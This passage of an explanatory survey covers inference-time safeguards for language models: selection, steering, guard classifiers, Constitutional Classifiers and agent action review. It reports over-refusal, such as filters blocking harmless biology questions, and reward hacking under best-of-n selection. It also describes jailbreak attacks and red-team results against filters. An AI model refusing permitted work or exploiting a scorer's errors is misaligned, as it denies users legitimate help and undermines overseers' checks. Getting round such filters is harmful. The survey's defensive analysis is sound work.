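The system accepted 70% fewer unacceptable answers, 63 instead of 210, but it also accepted 486 fewer acceptable ones, more than three for each unacceptable answer it avoided. Its recall, the share of acceptable answers that it accepted, fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. The higher thresholds seem to account for the whole safety gain, because with the same two batches and a threshold of zero, the system accepted 225 unacceptable answers. That version did reduce the average time per prompt, from 7.98 seconds to 6.16.

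The setting was also very narrow. A model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced human judgement, counting negative text as unacceptable. The simulated annotators chose by the same formula that the reward model assumes, which real annotators would follow only roughly. The 70% figure is evidence that the method can work under favourable conditions, but it gives little idea of how many harmful answers the method would stop in a real assistant.

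### Steering an answer while the policy writes it

Best-of-n finishes every candidate before choosing, even those that go wrong in the first sentence. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, instead trained a prefix scorer, which estimates the final score that an unfinished answer would get, on average, if the original policy completed it. The system can use these estimates for each token:

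new probability ∝ original probability × e^(λ × estimated final score)

Suppose the policy is about to answer the bank robbery request. It would begin with "Sorry" 30% of the time and "First" 70% of the time, and the estimated final scores are 2 for "Sorry" and −1 for "First". With λ = 1, the products are 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 and 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26. After rescaling, "Sorry" has a probability of about 90%.

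The system can also work in blocks, sampling several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeping the one with the highest estimate, and repeating until the answer is complete. The user can start reading after the first block, and the system needs fewer samples at a time. When the reward was the length of the reply, choosing among six continuations per block matched best-of-50. The drift bound helps explain this, because it adds up across blocks. Six samples allow a drift of up to 0.96 per block, so three blocks allow about 2.9, the same as best-of-50.

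The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were weaker. Steering each token barely improved on the training methods Mudgal and colleagues compared it with. Steering in blocks helped substantially but did not match best-of-n. The prefix scorers lost some of the signal from the reward model used to train them, matching 63% of human preferences on finished answers, compared with 71% for the reward model.

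Mudgal and colleagues trained a prefix scorer for the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and used it to steer a larger version without retraining the scorer. It did about as well as best-of-n there, both on length and on helpfulness and harmlessness. This is the most useful finding for a separate safety component, because a developer could upgrade the policy and keep the scorer, at least for a while. But the evidence covers only one model family, and helpfulness and harmlessness were scored together, so it is unclear whether harmlessness alone transferred.

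Transfer is less reliable for a prefix scorer than for a reward model that reads finished answers, because a prefix scorer's estimates depend on what the policy would write next. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, criticise this dependence with an example. One opening leads to an answer scoring 6 half the time and −6 the other half, so its estimate is 0. Another always leads to an answer scoring 4. The prefix scorer rates the second opening higher, although only the first can lead to the best answer. Rashid and colleagues train their own scorer to rate an opening by its best possible ending. When the score measures harmlessness, this seems dangerous unless something reliably steers the rest of the answer, because half the answers that start with the first opening would be very harmful.

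### A safety budget for each answer

*Safe RLHF* limited the average cost across answers, so very safe answers could offset dangerous ones. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply a limit to every answer instead. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget, and a cost model charges for harmful content as the policy writes. Leaving out a discount factor, the rule is

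remaining budget = previous budget − cost of the new text

The experiments used a cost budget of 10. Suppose the text so far has used 6, leaving 4, and the system samples two continuations. Continuation A would use 5 and leave −1, so it gets a very large penalty. Continuation B would use 1 and leave 3, so the system ranks it by helpfulness against other continuations that stay within budget. The search keeps the best few and repeats. If the cost model can only score finished answers, a small network called a critic uses the policy's internal state to predict whether any budget will remain at the end and how helpful the answer will be.

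The proof uses an infinite penalty for running out of budget, so any method of generating answers that has a nonzero chance of running out has an infinite expected penalty. A method with a finite expected penalty must therefore stay within budget with probability one, or "almost surely".

This result applies only to an ideal solution, and none exists for a prompt if the policy has no answer within the cost budget. InferenceGuard also only approximates the ideal, because it samples a limited number of continuations, uses a finite penalty, and may rely on a critic that makes mistakes. Costs must never be negative, or later text could restore budget that earlier text had used. The experiments used the cost model from *Safe RLHF*, which gives safe answers negative costs, so it would need an adjustment to meet this condition.

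On prompts from *PKU-SafeRLHF*, InferenceGuard fell short of the theorem with Alpaca-7B, keeping 91.04% of answers within budget. With Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, it kept 100% within budget. The search did better than the alternatives that Ji, Ramesh and colleagues tested, including best-of-n with the same budget.

A more serious problem is that the same cost model guided the search and decided which answers counted as safe. If it assigns no cost to a harmful recipe disguised as chemistry homework, the recipe passes with its full budget left, and all the theorem's assumptions still hold. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work, though a cost model is most likely to be wrong on those prompts. The method is better understood as a way to enforce a cost model's judgements than as a guarantee of safe answers.

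### Reward hacking under selection

Best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, often picks one that the scorer has overrated. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. In one experiment, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the scorer accurate except on the 5% of answers it scored highest, where higher scores meant worse answers. The chance that the chosen answer comes from that 5% is 56% with 16 samples and 92% with 50. As n increased, the true quality of the chosen answer rose at first and then fell.

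Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find, but the theorem is too broad as stated. If the good answers are those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the score, together with the top 0.1%, the chance of returning a good answer is 45% for n = 1, 76% for n = 4, 10% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. It is reasonable to expect a single peak if the scorer fails only near the top of its range, but several values of n are worth testing.

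One remedy is to choose less greedily. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With scores of 3, 2 and 1 and λ = 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. A large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 makes every candidate equally likely. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as n grows, the result approaches the policy that maximises the training objective with its drift penalty, and that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. In the experiment with the misleading top 5%, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onward. Finding that λ requires a set of answers with trustworthy scores, from people or a much better judge.

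Even with a strong reward model, selecting from more answers can lower accuracy. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, used a leading open reward model to select answers to hard multiple-choice questions. As they increased n from 2 to 48, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. Selection still beat the policy alone in their main comparison, where best-of-64 scored 52.5% and the policy scored 44.1%.

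#### Calibrated pools and gradient guidance

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) extend soft best-of-n to several scorers. They fit a weight for each scorer on 200 examples with known correct answers, and a misleading scorer can get a negative weight. They tested this on science questions with images, pairing a policy that was right 63.4% of the time on its own with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, following it would have greatly reduced accuracy. A negative weight made the scorer useful, because an answer it favoured was probably wrong.

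They then pooled four small language models on school mathematics, using the probability each model gave to an answer as its score. The pool usually improved more steadily with n than any single scorer. However, when the strongest model, which was right 81.5% of the time by itself, wrote the answers, all the methods finished within a few points of one another.

Neither test involved safety, where fixed weights could fail badly. The harmless-only reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained favoured refusal on nearly every XSTest request, safe or unsafe. Reversing their scores would correct the preference on most safe requests but make it wrong on nearly all unsafe ones. A set of 200 calibration examples is also likely to miss rare failures.

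Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO, intervenes while the policy is generating text. When the policy is very uncertain about the next token, GGRO uses the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the score would change with different tokens, to choose a token likely to raise the score. The policy then continues to the next uncertain point. GGRO repeats this a few times and keeps the highest-scoring version of the segment.

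The table shows results for two pairs of policy and reward model. The attacks supply the start of a compliant answer to a harmful request, and the policy continues it.

| Policy | Method | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 54.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 67.8% | 1.6% |
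| Llama 3.2 3B | Best-of-64 | 65.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GGRO | 59.4% | 1.2% |

For the larger pair, best-of-64 reduced both kinds of error. GGRO stopped more attacks than best-of-64 but also produced more refusals. In a separate test, removing the gradients raised the attack success rate from 26% to 38%, so the gradients seem to matter. With the weaker pair, best-of-64 had almost no effect on how many attacks succeeded. Even in the best result, about a quarter of attacks succeeded.

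GGRO's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions kept rising with more computation. Lin and Zhang attribute this to GGRO choosing among fewer than ten candidates at a time. The result is encouraging, but following a scorer's gradient is also a direct way to find the scorer's errors, and a longer search might exploit them as best-of-n does.

### Running cost compared with retraining

Best-of-16 generates 16 answers for every one it returns. The system can generate them in parallel, so the user may not wait much longer than the slowest answer takes, but a million requests still require 15 million extra answers. Retraining takes a lot of compute at the start and then adds almost none per answer.

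Rashid and colleagues measured both kinds of cost for a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarises forum posts. They compared steering against training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

| Method | Minutes for 100 summaries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 2 | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | 29 | 1.15 |
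| Rashid and colleagues' scorer | 5 | 2.05 |
| PPO | 2 | 2.05 |
| DPO | 2 | 2.08 |

Controlled Decoding was slow because it called the scorer separately for each of about ten possible next tokens, which added up to roughly 600 calls per summary. Rashid and colleagues' scorer rates every possible next token in one call, so it needed 53 calls per summary.

Training the scorer did not clearly take less compute than retraining the policy, which is steering's usual advantage. The scorer took 70 minutes on four GPUs, while DPO took 150 minutes on one GPU of the same type, so the scorer used nearly twice as much GPU time. The comparison favours DPO because it updated only a small set of added weights. Steering also added 3 minutes per 100 summaries. If generation ran on similar hardware, the extra time would equal DPO's training time after about 5,000 summaries.

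Selection takes longer when the answers are long. On one GPU, Lin and Zhang's best-of-64 took 1,293 minutes for 100 of the hard multiple-choice questions, or about 13 minutes each, while GGRO took 367. On short chat replies, GGRO was slower, taking 252 minutes compared with 201 for best-of-64.

For a busy product, it is probably cheaper to train the policy and save selection for requests where a mistake would be serious. Selection is also useful when a developer needs to apply a new scorer immediately or can't change the policy's weights. Training and selection can also be combined. When Mudgal and colleagues added block-by-block steering to a policy already trained with DPO, eight samples per block gave about the same result as 32 with the original policy.

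## Blocking harmful answers in deployment

Best-of-n needs a minimum score in case every candidate is bad. A filter applies such a minimum to a single answer and usually substitutes a refusal if the answer scores below it.

### What a filter needs

The same threshold has to work for every prompt, so a pairwise score can't be used directly because it has no fixed zero. The filter also has to raise very few false alarms, because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It stops 90 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones. The table varies the false-alarm rate and the number of harmful exchanges, with the share of harmful exchanges caught held at 90%.

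| Harmful exchanges per million | False-alarm rate | Harmful stopped | Harmless stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 90 | 3,800 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 9,000 | 495 | 95% |

Lowering the threshold stops more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones. If the filter in the third row caught 99% instead of 90%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 0.5%, it would stop nine more harmful exchanges and about 4,500 more harmless ones, or 500 for each extra catch. That ratio could be worth accepting to block help with a pathogen, but far too high for blocking rude jokes.

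Most published tests of guard classifiers can't show whether a filter meets this standard. They usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a test in which half the texts are harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 90, yet it would block about 100,000 harmless exchanges in the million above. Small tests also can't measure low false-alarm rates precisely. A filter that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless answers could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. A developer needs about 200,000 harmless exchanges to measure a rate of 0.05% to within about a fifth of its value.

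Speed matters because the user is waiting for the answer. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured an average of 1.54 seconds per check for Llama Guard in one set of tests. A filter can avoid most of the delay by checking the text while the policy writes it. But it then has to judge unfinished answers, and each check is another chance of a false alarm.

Finally, attackers can try repeatedly to defeat a filter. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but recall on a fixed set of harmful answers is still a poor measure of security, so developers also need people to test the filter by attacking it.

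### Open guard classifiers

A developer can download a guard classifier instead of building one. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 of these classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard series and Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Most can check both the user's prompt and the policy's response.

Responses seem harder to judge than prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes an open guard trained from a written constitution, reports that its predecessor averaged an F1 of about 91 to 92 on seven tests of harmful prompts. On each of the three tests that label both prompts and responses, responses were harder to classify for a model of the same size. Another recent guard, Nemotron-3.5-Safety, averaged 80 on six tests of responses, with scores from 63 to 87.

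These figures depend heavily on how the tester sets up the guard. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists an F1 of 86.3, taken from the Qwen team, for ShieldGemma-9B on XSTest responses. In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) report 36.2 for the same guard on what appears to be the same test. A different threshold or instructions might explain the gap. Developers should measure a guard in the configuration their product will use.

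Guards also do worse on prompts written to get past them. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard classified 89.3% of ordinary prompts correctly but only 74.1% of adversarial ones. Some failures occur because the guard wasn't trained on the relevant category of harm. ShieldGemma was trained on four kinds of harm and missed a request for advice on living secretly in an abandoned ski lodge, which is labeled in the test as planning a crime.

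Zheng and colleagues built RSafe to try to fix this. It is a 7-billion-parameter guard that reads a list of safety categories along with the text, reasons about whether the text violates any of them, and gives a verdict. They trained it with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 public examples, rewarding correct verdicts and the required format. Giving it the categories of a test it hadn't trained on at run time raised its F1 on that test from 77 to 82. This makes the guard easier to adapt to a new rule, provided the developer can name the category in advance. But its accuracy on adversarial prompts reached only 79.1%, and writing out the reasoning may be too slow for a filter.

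### DeepSeek's keyword list and reviewer

A general language model can also check answers for harm. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the two-stage filter on DeepSeek's service. After each turn, the system compares the user's message with a list of words that often appear in risky conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the message and the answer to DeepSeek-V3 with 11 written standards. DeepSeek-V3 lists any standards the answer breaks, and the system uses that list to decide whether to retract the answer.

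The standards cover weapons and self-harm, but also profanity, unverified investment tips, and promises to send emails that the assistant can't send. DeepSeek can edit the standards without retraining anything, and it recommends that other companies serving its model build a similar system. The keyword stage lowers the cost by sending fewer exchanges to the reviewer, but the reviewer can't catch harmful exchanges that the keywords miss. If the list matched 90% of harmful exchanges and the reviewer caught 95% of those, the system would catch 85.5%, and even a perfect reviewer couldn't raise that above 90%.

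DeepSeek tested the system on 1,120 questions about sensitive topics, half in Chinese and half in English, and then again with the questions wrapped in jailbreak prompts from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o sorted the answers into unsafe, rejected and safe, where a safe answer addresses the question and points out the risk. The table gives the percentages of unsafe and rejected answers, and the remaining answers were safe.

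| System | Questions | Safe | Unsafe | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Ordinary | 69.2 | 25.2 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | Ordinary | 64.2 | 8.5 | 27.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ordinary | 85.7 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jailbreak | 12.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | Jailbreak | 8.4 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jailbreak | 51.9 | 26.2 | 21.9 |

The filter greatly reduced unsafe answers, entirely by refusing. On the ordinary questions, rejections rose by 21.7 percentage points. If the policy's answers were otherwise the same, 16.7 of those points replaced unsafe answers and 5.0 replaced safe ones, so the filter rejected about 7% of the safe answers. Under jailbreaks, the policy gave few safe answers, and the filter rejected about 31% of them.

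Whether this is an improvement depends on how rejections are scored. In a related test in 50 languages, DeepSeek gave a safe answer 5 points, a rejection 4 and an unsafe answer 0. With that scoring, the filter raises the result on the ordinary questions from 74% of the maximum to 86%. If a rejection scored 0, the result would fall from 69% to 64%. The filter improves the result as long as a rejection gets more than about 23% of the points for a safe answer, which seems a reasonable assumption for questions like these.

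On ordinary questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unsafe rate was close to that of the filtered DeepSeek-R1, with far fewer rejections, which shows that refusing is not the only way to be safe. A better-trained policy can write a safe answer where this kind of filter can only block the answer. Under jailbreaks, the filter did more to prevent unsafe answers than Claude's training and safeguards did, and little is lost by refusing if the person asking is an attacker.

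All the test questions were about sensitive topics, so the figures don't measure how often the filter interrupts ordinary use. The jailbreak prompts were a fixed collection. The unsafe rate was lower on them (4.3%) than on plain questions (8.5%), perhaps only because such prompts are easy to recognise.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains dedicated classifiers for the much narrower job of blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company generated training examples from a written constitution, which allows help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making a banned chemical weapon. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it used 23.7% more compute and refused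 0.38% more harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. Some attacks had beaten the earlier system because it judged prompts and answers separately, and an answer that looks innocent alone may be plainly harmful when read with its prompt. The team replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer as the policy writes it. They didn't need to train a new model, because the existing prompt classifier worked well in this role even though it hadn't been trained for it.

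#### A cheap first stage

Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the team put a smaller one in front of it. The small classifier flags anything suspicious, and only flagged exchanges go to the large one. A false alarm at the first stage costs some compute but doesn't produce a refusal, so the first threshold can be very cautious. The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage. The cost per exchange is therefore

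1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

of the cost of running the large classifier on everything. The two-stage system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, though more than half of that saving came from newer models and faster software.

#### Probes on the policy's activations

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the policy has already computed. At each token, the probe takes the policy's activations a, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds the results to a constant b:

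probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

For one 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Training the probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe toward 50% throughout the shared paragraph. The team weighted each position's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability. If z is −4 at a position in the opening and 3 at one in the harmful part, the second gets over 99.9% of their combined weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so one odd token couldn't trigger the filter.

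On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did nearly as well as the large classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either, because their scores were less alike than those of two separate classifiers, which often share blind spots. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the large classifier, and the decision rests on

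0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 1.5 and the classifier −2.5, the total is −0.30, so the classifier's doubts outweigh the probe's suspicion.

The probe saves compute but makes the system somewhat less modular. Its weights work only with one policy's activations, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new policy, and probably after any substantial further training of the old one. A company that uses someone else's model through an API that returns only text can't use a probe at all. A developer can reuse the separate classifier with other policies, but without the probe the system would lose much of its accuracy and most of its compute savings.

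#### Red-team results

Anthropic tested each version by paying people to look for a single method that would draw out detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A method counted as a serious failure if it worked on more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table shows compute relative to the two-classifier design, which is set at 100.

| System | Compute | Serious failures | Attempts | Production requests refused |
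|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's overhead is impressively low, down to what Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The 0.05% refusal rate, or about 500 refusals per million requests, comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Most of the drop doesn't come from the new design, since the version with separate classifiers in this comparison already refused only 0.073%.

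There is less evidence on robustness because serious failures were rare. The final system had one in 198,000 attempts, while the separate classifiers had 13 in 695,000. If the two were equally vulnerable per attempt, a result at least this favourable to the final system would happen about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so judging answers together with their prompts probably helps. The comparison is imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models, and the target questions and payments also changed.

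Nobody in the paid programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two systems. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found such methods for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system are good evidence that it stops most people, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a skilled and well-funded team. Successful attacks may also make the model's answers less accurate. Two of the methods that worked on the earlier classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

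The narrow scope partly explains the low refusal rate. Very few conversations relate even loosely to weapons of mass destruction, whereas DeepSeek's 11 standards could apply to a conversation about shares, religion or a headache. It would be much harder to keep the refusal rate at 0.05% with a filter that covered DeepSeek's whole list.

### Filters on 2026 models

A filter can be modular enough to be the main difference between two products. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. When its classifiers flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners that defend critical software.

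Applying different filters to different users also addresses a limit of any filter that sees only text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the harmfulness of many requests depends on who is asking and why. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask exactly the same question about a virus. No classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, but a developer can check who the user is and apply a different filter.

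Anthropic acknowledged at Fable 5's launch that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the system fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The independent tester seconds0 tried 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and the classifier blocked 43 of them, including every question on high-school biology but none on mathematics or philosophy.

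These rates are hundreds of times higher than 0.05%, which comes from a different system and, more importantly, from different traffic. Suppose biology questions make up 0.5% of all requests and a filter blocks 10% of them and nothing else. Its overall refusal rate is 0.05%, but a biologist would find it close to unusable. Developers should report false-alarm rates for subjects close to the forbidden one as well as for all traffic.

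Anthropic has since loosened some of the filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the classifiers on that model, which was released in July, were also meant to trigger 85% less often, and that the trigger rate on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Such large reductions were possible because the first thresholds were so strict. These figures don't measure how many harmful requests the looser filters let through.

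Fable 5.1 was an exception to this trend. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. A harmful request that the filter misses is more dangerous when the policy is more capable, so the best threshold can change even if the filter doesn't. According to Anthropic's help page for the Fable models, including the current Fable 5.2, classifiers check every request, and an Opus model may answer most of the blocked ones. Some, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer. If the weaker model can handle the question safely, a fallback makes a false alarm much less disruptive than a refusal does.

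Less is public about how other companies' filters perform. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's as a two-stage design in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden biological risk. If the finding is right, these systems react more to alarming vocabulary than to danger. But LatchBio makes software for biologists, whose work is disrupted by false alarms, and its test couldn't separate the effect of the filters from that of the rest of each system.

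Developers can reduce the trade-off by adding slower checks that don't have to decide immediately. Anthropic backs its blocking classifiers with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. When its classifier for nuclear weapons flagged harmless conversations about the news, reviewing several flagged conversations together correctly cleared them. Slower checks can't stop a user from reading a harmful answer, but they can identify accounts that repeatedly seek them.

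A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it, and measuring its accuracy doesn't show whether some traffic bypasses it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's own risk report, that the company's biology classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

### Training the policy with its filter in mind

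The systems described so far treat the policy as fixed. *Don't Walk the Line* instead trains the policy with Boundary Guidance, which gives a bonus for answers far from the filter's threshold. The concern is that a policy trained only to avoid the filter will produce answers just on the permitted side of that threshold.

The paper supports the method with a short proof. Let t be the filter's score for how unsafe an answer is. Assume that as t rises, the value of showing the answer never rises and the value of blocking it never falls, and that the two values are equal at the threshold. The system takes the better of the two actions, so its value is lowest at the threshold and never falls as t moves away in either direction.

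"Never falls" can mean "stays the same." Suppose that showing a safe answer is worth 1, showing an unsafe one is worth −1, and blocking is worth 0. If t is a well-calibrated probability that the answer is unsafe, showing the answer is worth 1 − 2t on average, and the blocking threshold is 0.5. A borderline answer is then worth 0, a plainly safe one with t = 0.02 is worth 0.96, and a plainly unsafe one with t = 0.98 is still worth 0, because the filter blocks it. Yet the method gives the last two the same bonus, which makes sense only if blocking a plainly unsafe answer is worth as much as giving the user a good one.

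The experiments used four small policies, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 scored what the user would see, and a blocked answer counted as perfectly harmless and minimally helpful.

| Policy | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

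Harmfulness fell for every policy. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, hardly changed except in the smallest model, and the changes for the 7B and 14B models were not statistically significant. These are good results for a simple change to the reward. However, the comparison is with the original policy behind the same filter, so it doesn't show that steering away from the threshold works better than training the policy to be plainly safe. About half the prompts were jailbreaks, far more than a normal product receives, and answers in training were limited to 96 tokens.

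Two further experiments show how the method can fail. In one, the reward encouraged plainly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. Harmfulness rose for three of the four policies, roughly doubling for the largest, because the policies wrote more explicit answers and the filter still missed some of them. The other experiment used weaker filters and no helpfulness reward. With the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but helpfulness also fell from 2.99 to 2.10. The smallest policy, when trained on Llama Guard's signal alone, ended up refusing almost everything.

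*Don't Walk the Line* acknowledges that the method could increase the filter's confident errors, since it rewards confidence whether or not the filter is right. The paper also leaves open what happens if the developer later changes the filter. A policy that has learned to avoid outputs near one filter's threshold may produce outputs near another's. This dependence on a particular filter makes the system less modular. Probes also reduce modularity, but by making the filter depend on the policy.

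### Reward models as filters

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of reward models and guard classifiers as filters on the same traffic. *Don't Walk the Line* compares them only as training signals. With the filter in place, policies trained on the guard's signal alone did as well as or better than those trained on the reward model alone, except for the smallest policy, which collapsed into refusals. This doesn't show which is the better filter, because a model that provides a good training signal can still filter poorly.

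The closest evidence on filtering comes from *Safe RLHF*, whose cost model classified answers far more accurately when it was trained on safe and unsafe labels as well as comparisons. The labels seem to matter more than whether the developer calls the result a reward model or a guard. A harmlessness scorer trained with such labels is close to a guard classifier, but even that cost model's 95.6% accuracy is far below what filtering would require given the base rates.

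A fair comparison would train both kinds of scorer from the same base model on the same answers. It would then set each threshold to flag the same small share of ordinary conversations (Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat) and count how many harmful answers each scorer caught. Some of those answers should come from people trying to defeat the filter, and some from a policy trained against the reward model. Without such a test, a developer who has only a pairwise reward model would probably do better to retrain it on safe and unsafe labels than to look for a cut-off in its existing scores.

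## Reviewing an AI agent's actions before they are carried out

A filter can judge a bomb recipe by reading it, but the harm from an agent's action usually comes later and may not be apparent from the proposed action. For example, to score a command that stops every Python process, a reviewer has to predict what the command will do on that particular machine, which might run a hospital's booking system.

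Harm can also come from a series of actions that each look harmless. An agent might delete old backups to free up space, then make a database change that only those backups could have reversed. Blocking an action can also be unsafe. A chat system can replace a bad answer with a refusal, but a model that refuses to steer a car away from an obstacle may cause a crash.

### Judging actions in a driving simulator

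*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), the source of the car example, tested how well language models predict the consequences of actions. In a simple simulator, a model read a text description of the car's position, the obstacles and the road's edges. At each step it chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The models also judged whether proposed actions were safe, meaning that the car could still avoid a crash afterwards.

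The table compares four general models, guided only by a prompt, with ReGuard, a 1-billion-parameter model that the team trained in the simulator. The last column shows how often the car reached its goal when the model did all the steering.

| Reviewer | Safe actions approved | Unsafe actions flagged | Average of the two | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2% | 92% | 47% | 39.5% |
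| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 74% | 49.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 5% | 50% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52% | 58% | 55% | 22.3% |
| ReGuard | 99% | 56% | 77.5% | 77.3% |

A reviewer that approved everything or flipped a coin would average 50%. GPT-5 rejected nearly every action and Llama approved nearly every one, so neither was much use. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because an action counted as safe only if the reviewer's own steering could have avoided a crash afterwards. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-5 had little chance to reason. A current model with time to reason might do much better, but a developer would have to test that.

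ReGuard learned from crashes in the simulator instead of from labels on text. For each action, it estimates

value = smallest distance to a crash on the best path that remains after the action

Suppose going straight leaves the car 4 metres from the nearest obstacle, but even the best steering after that brings the distance to 1 metre and then to −1, which is a collision. Turning left leaves it 3 metres away, then 2, then 2. A reviewer that looked only one step ahead would prefer going straight. ReGuard would compare −1 with 2 and choose the left turn.

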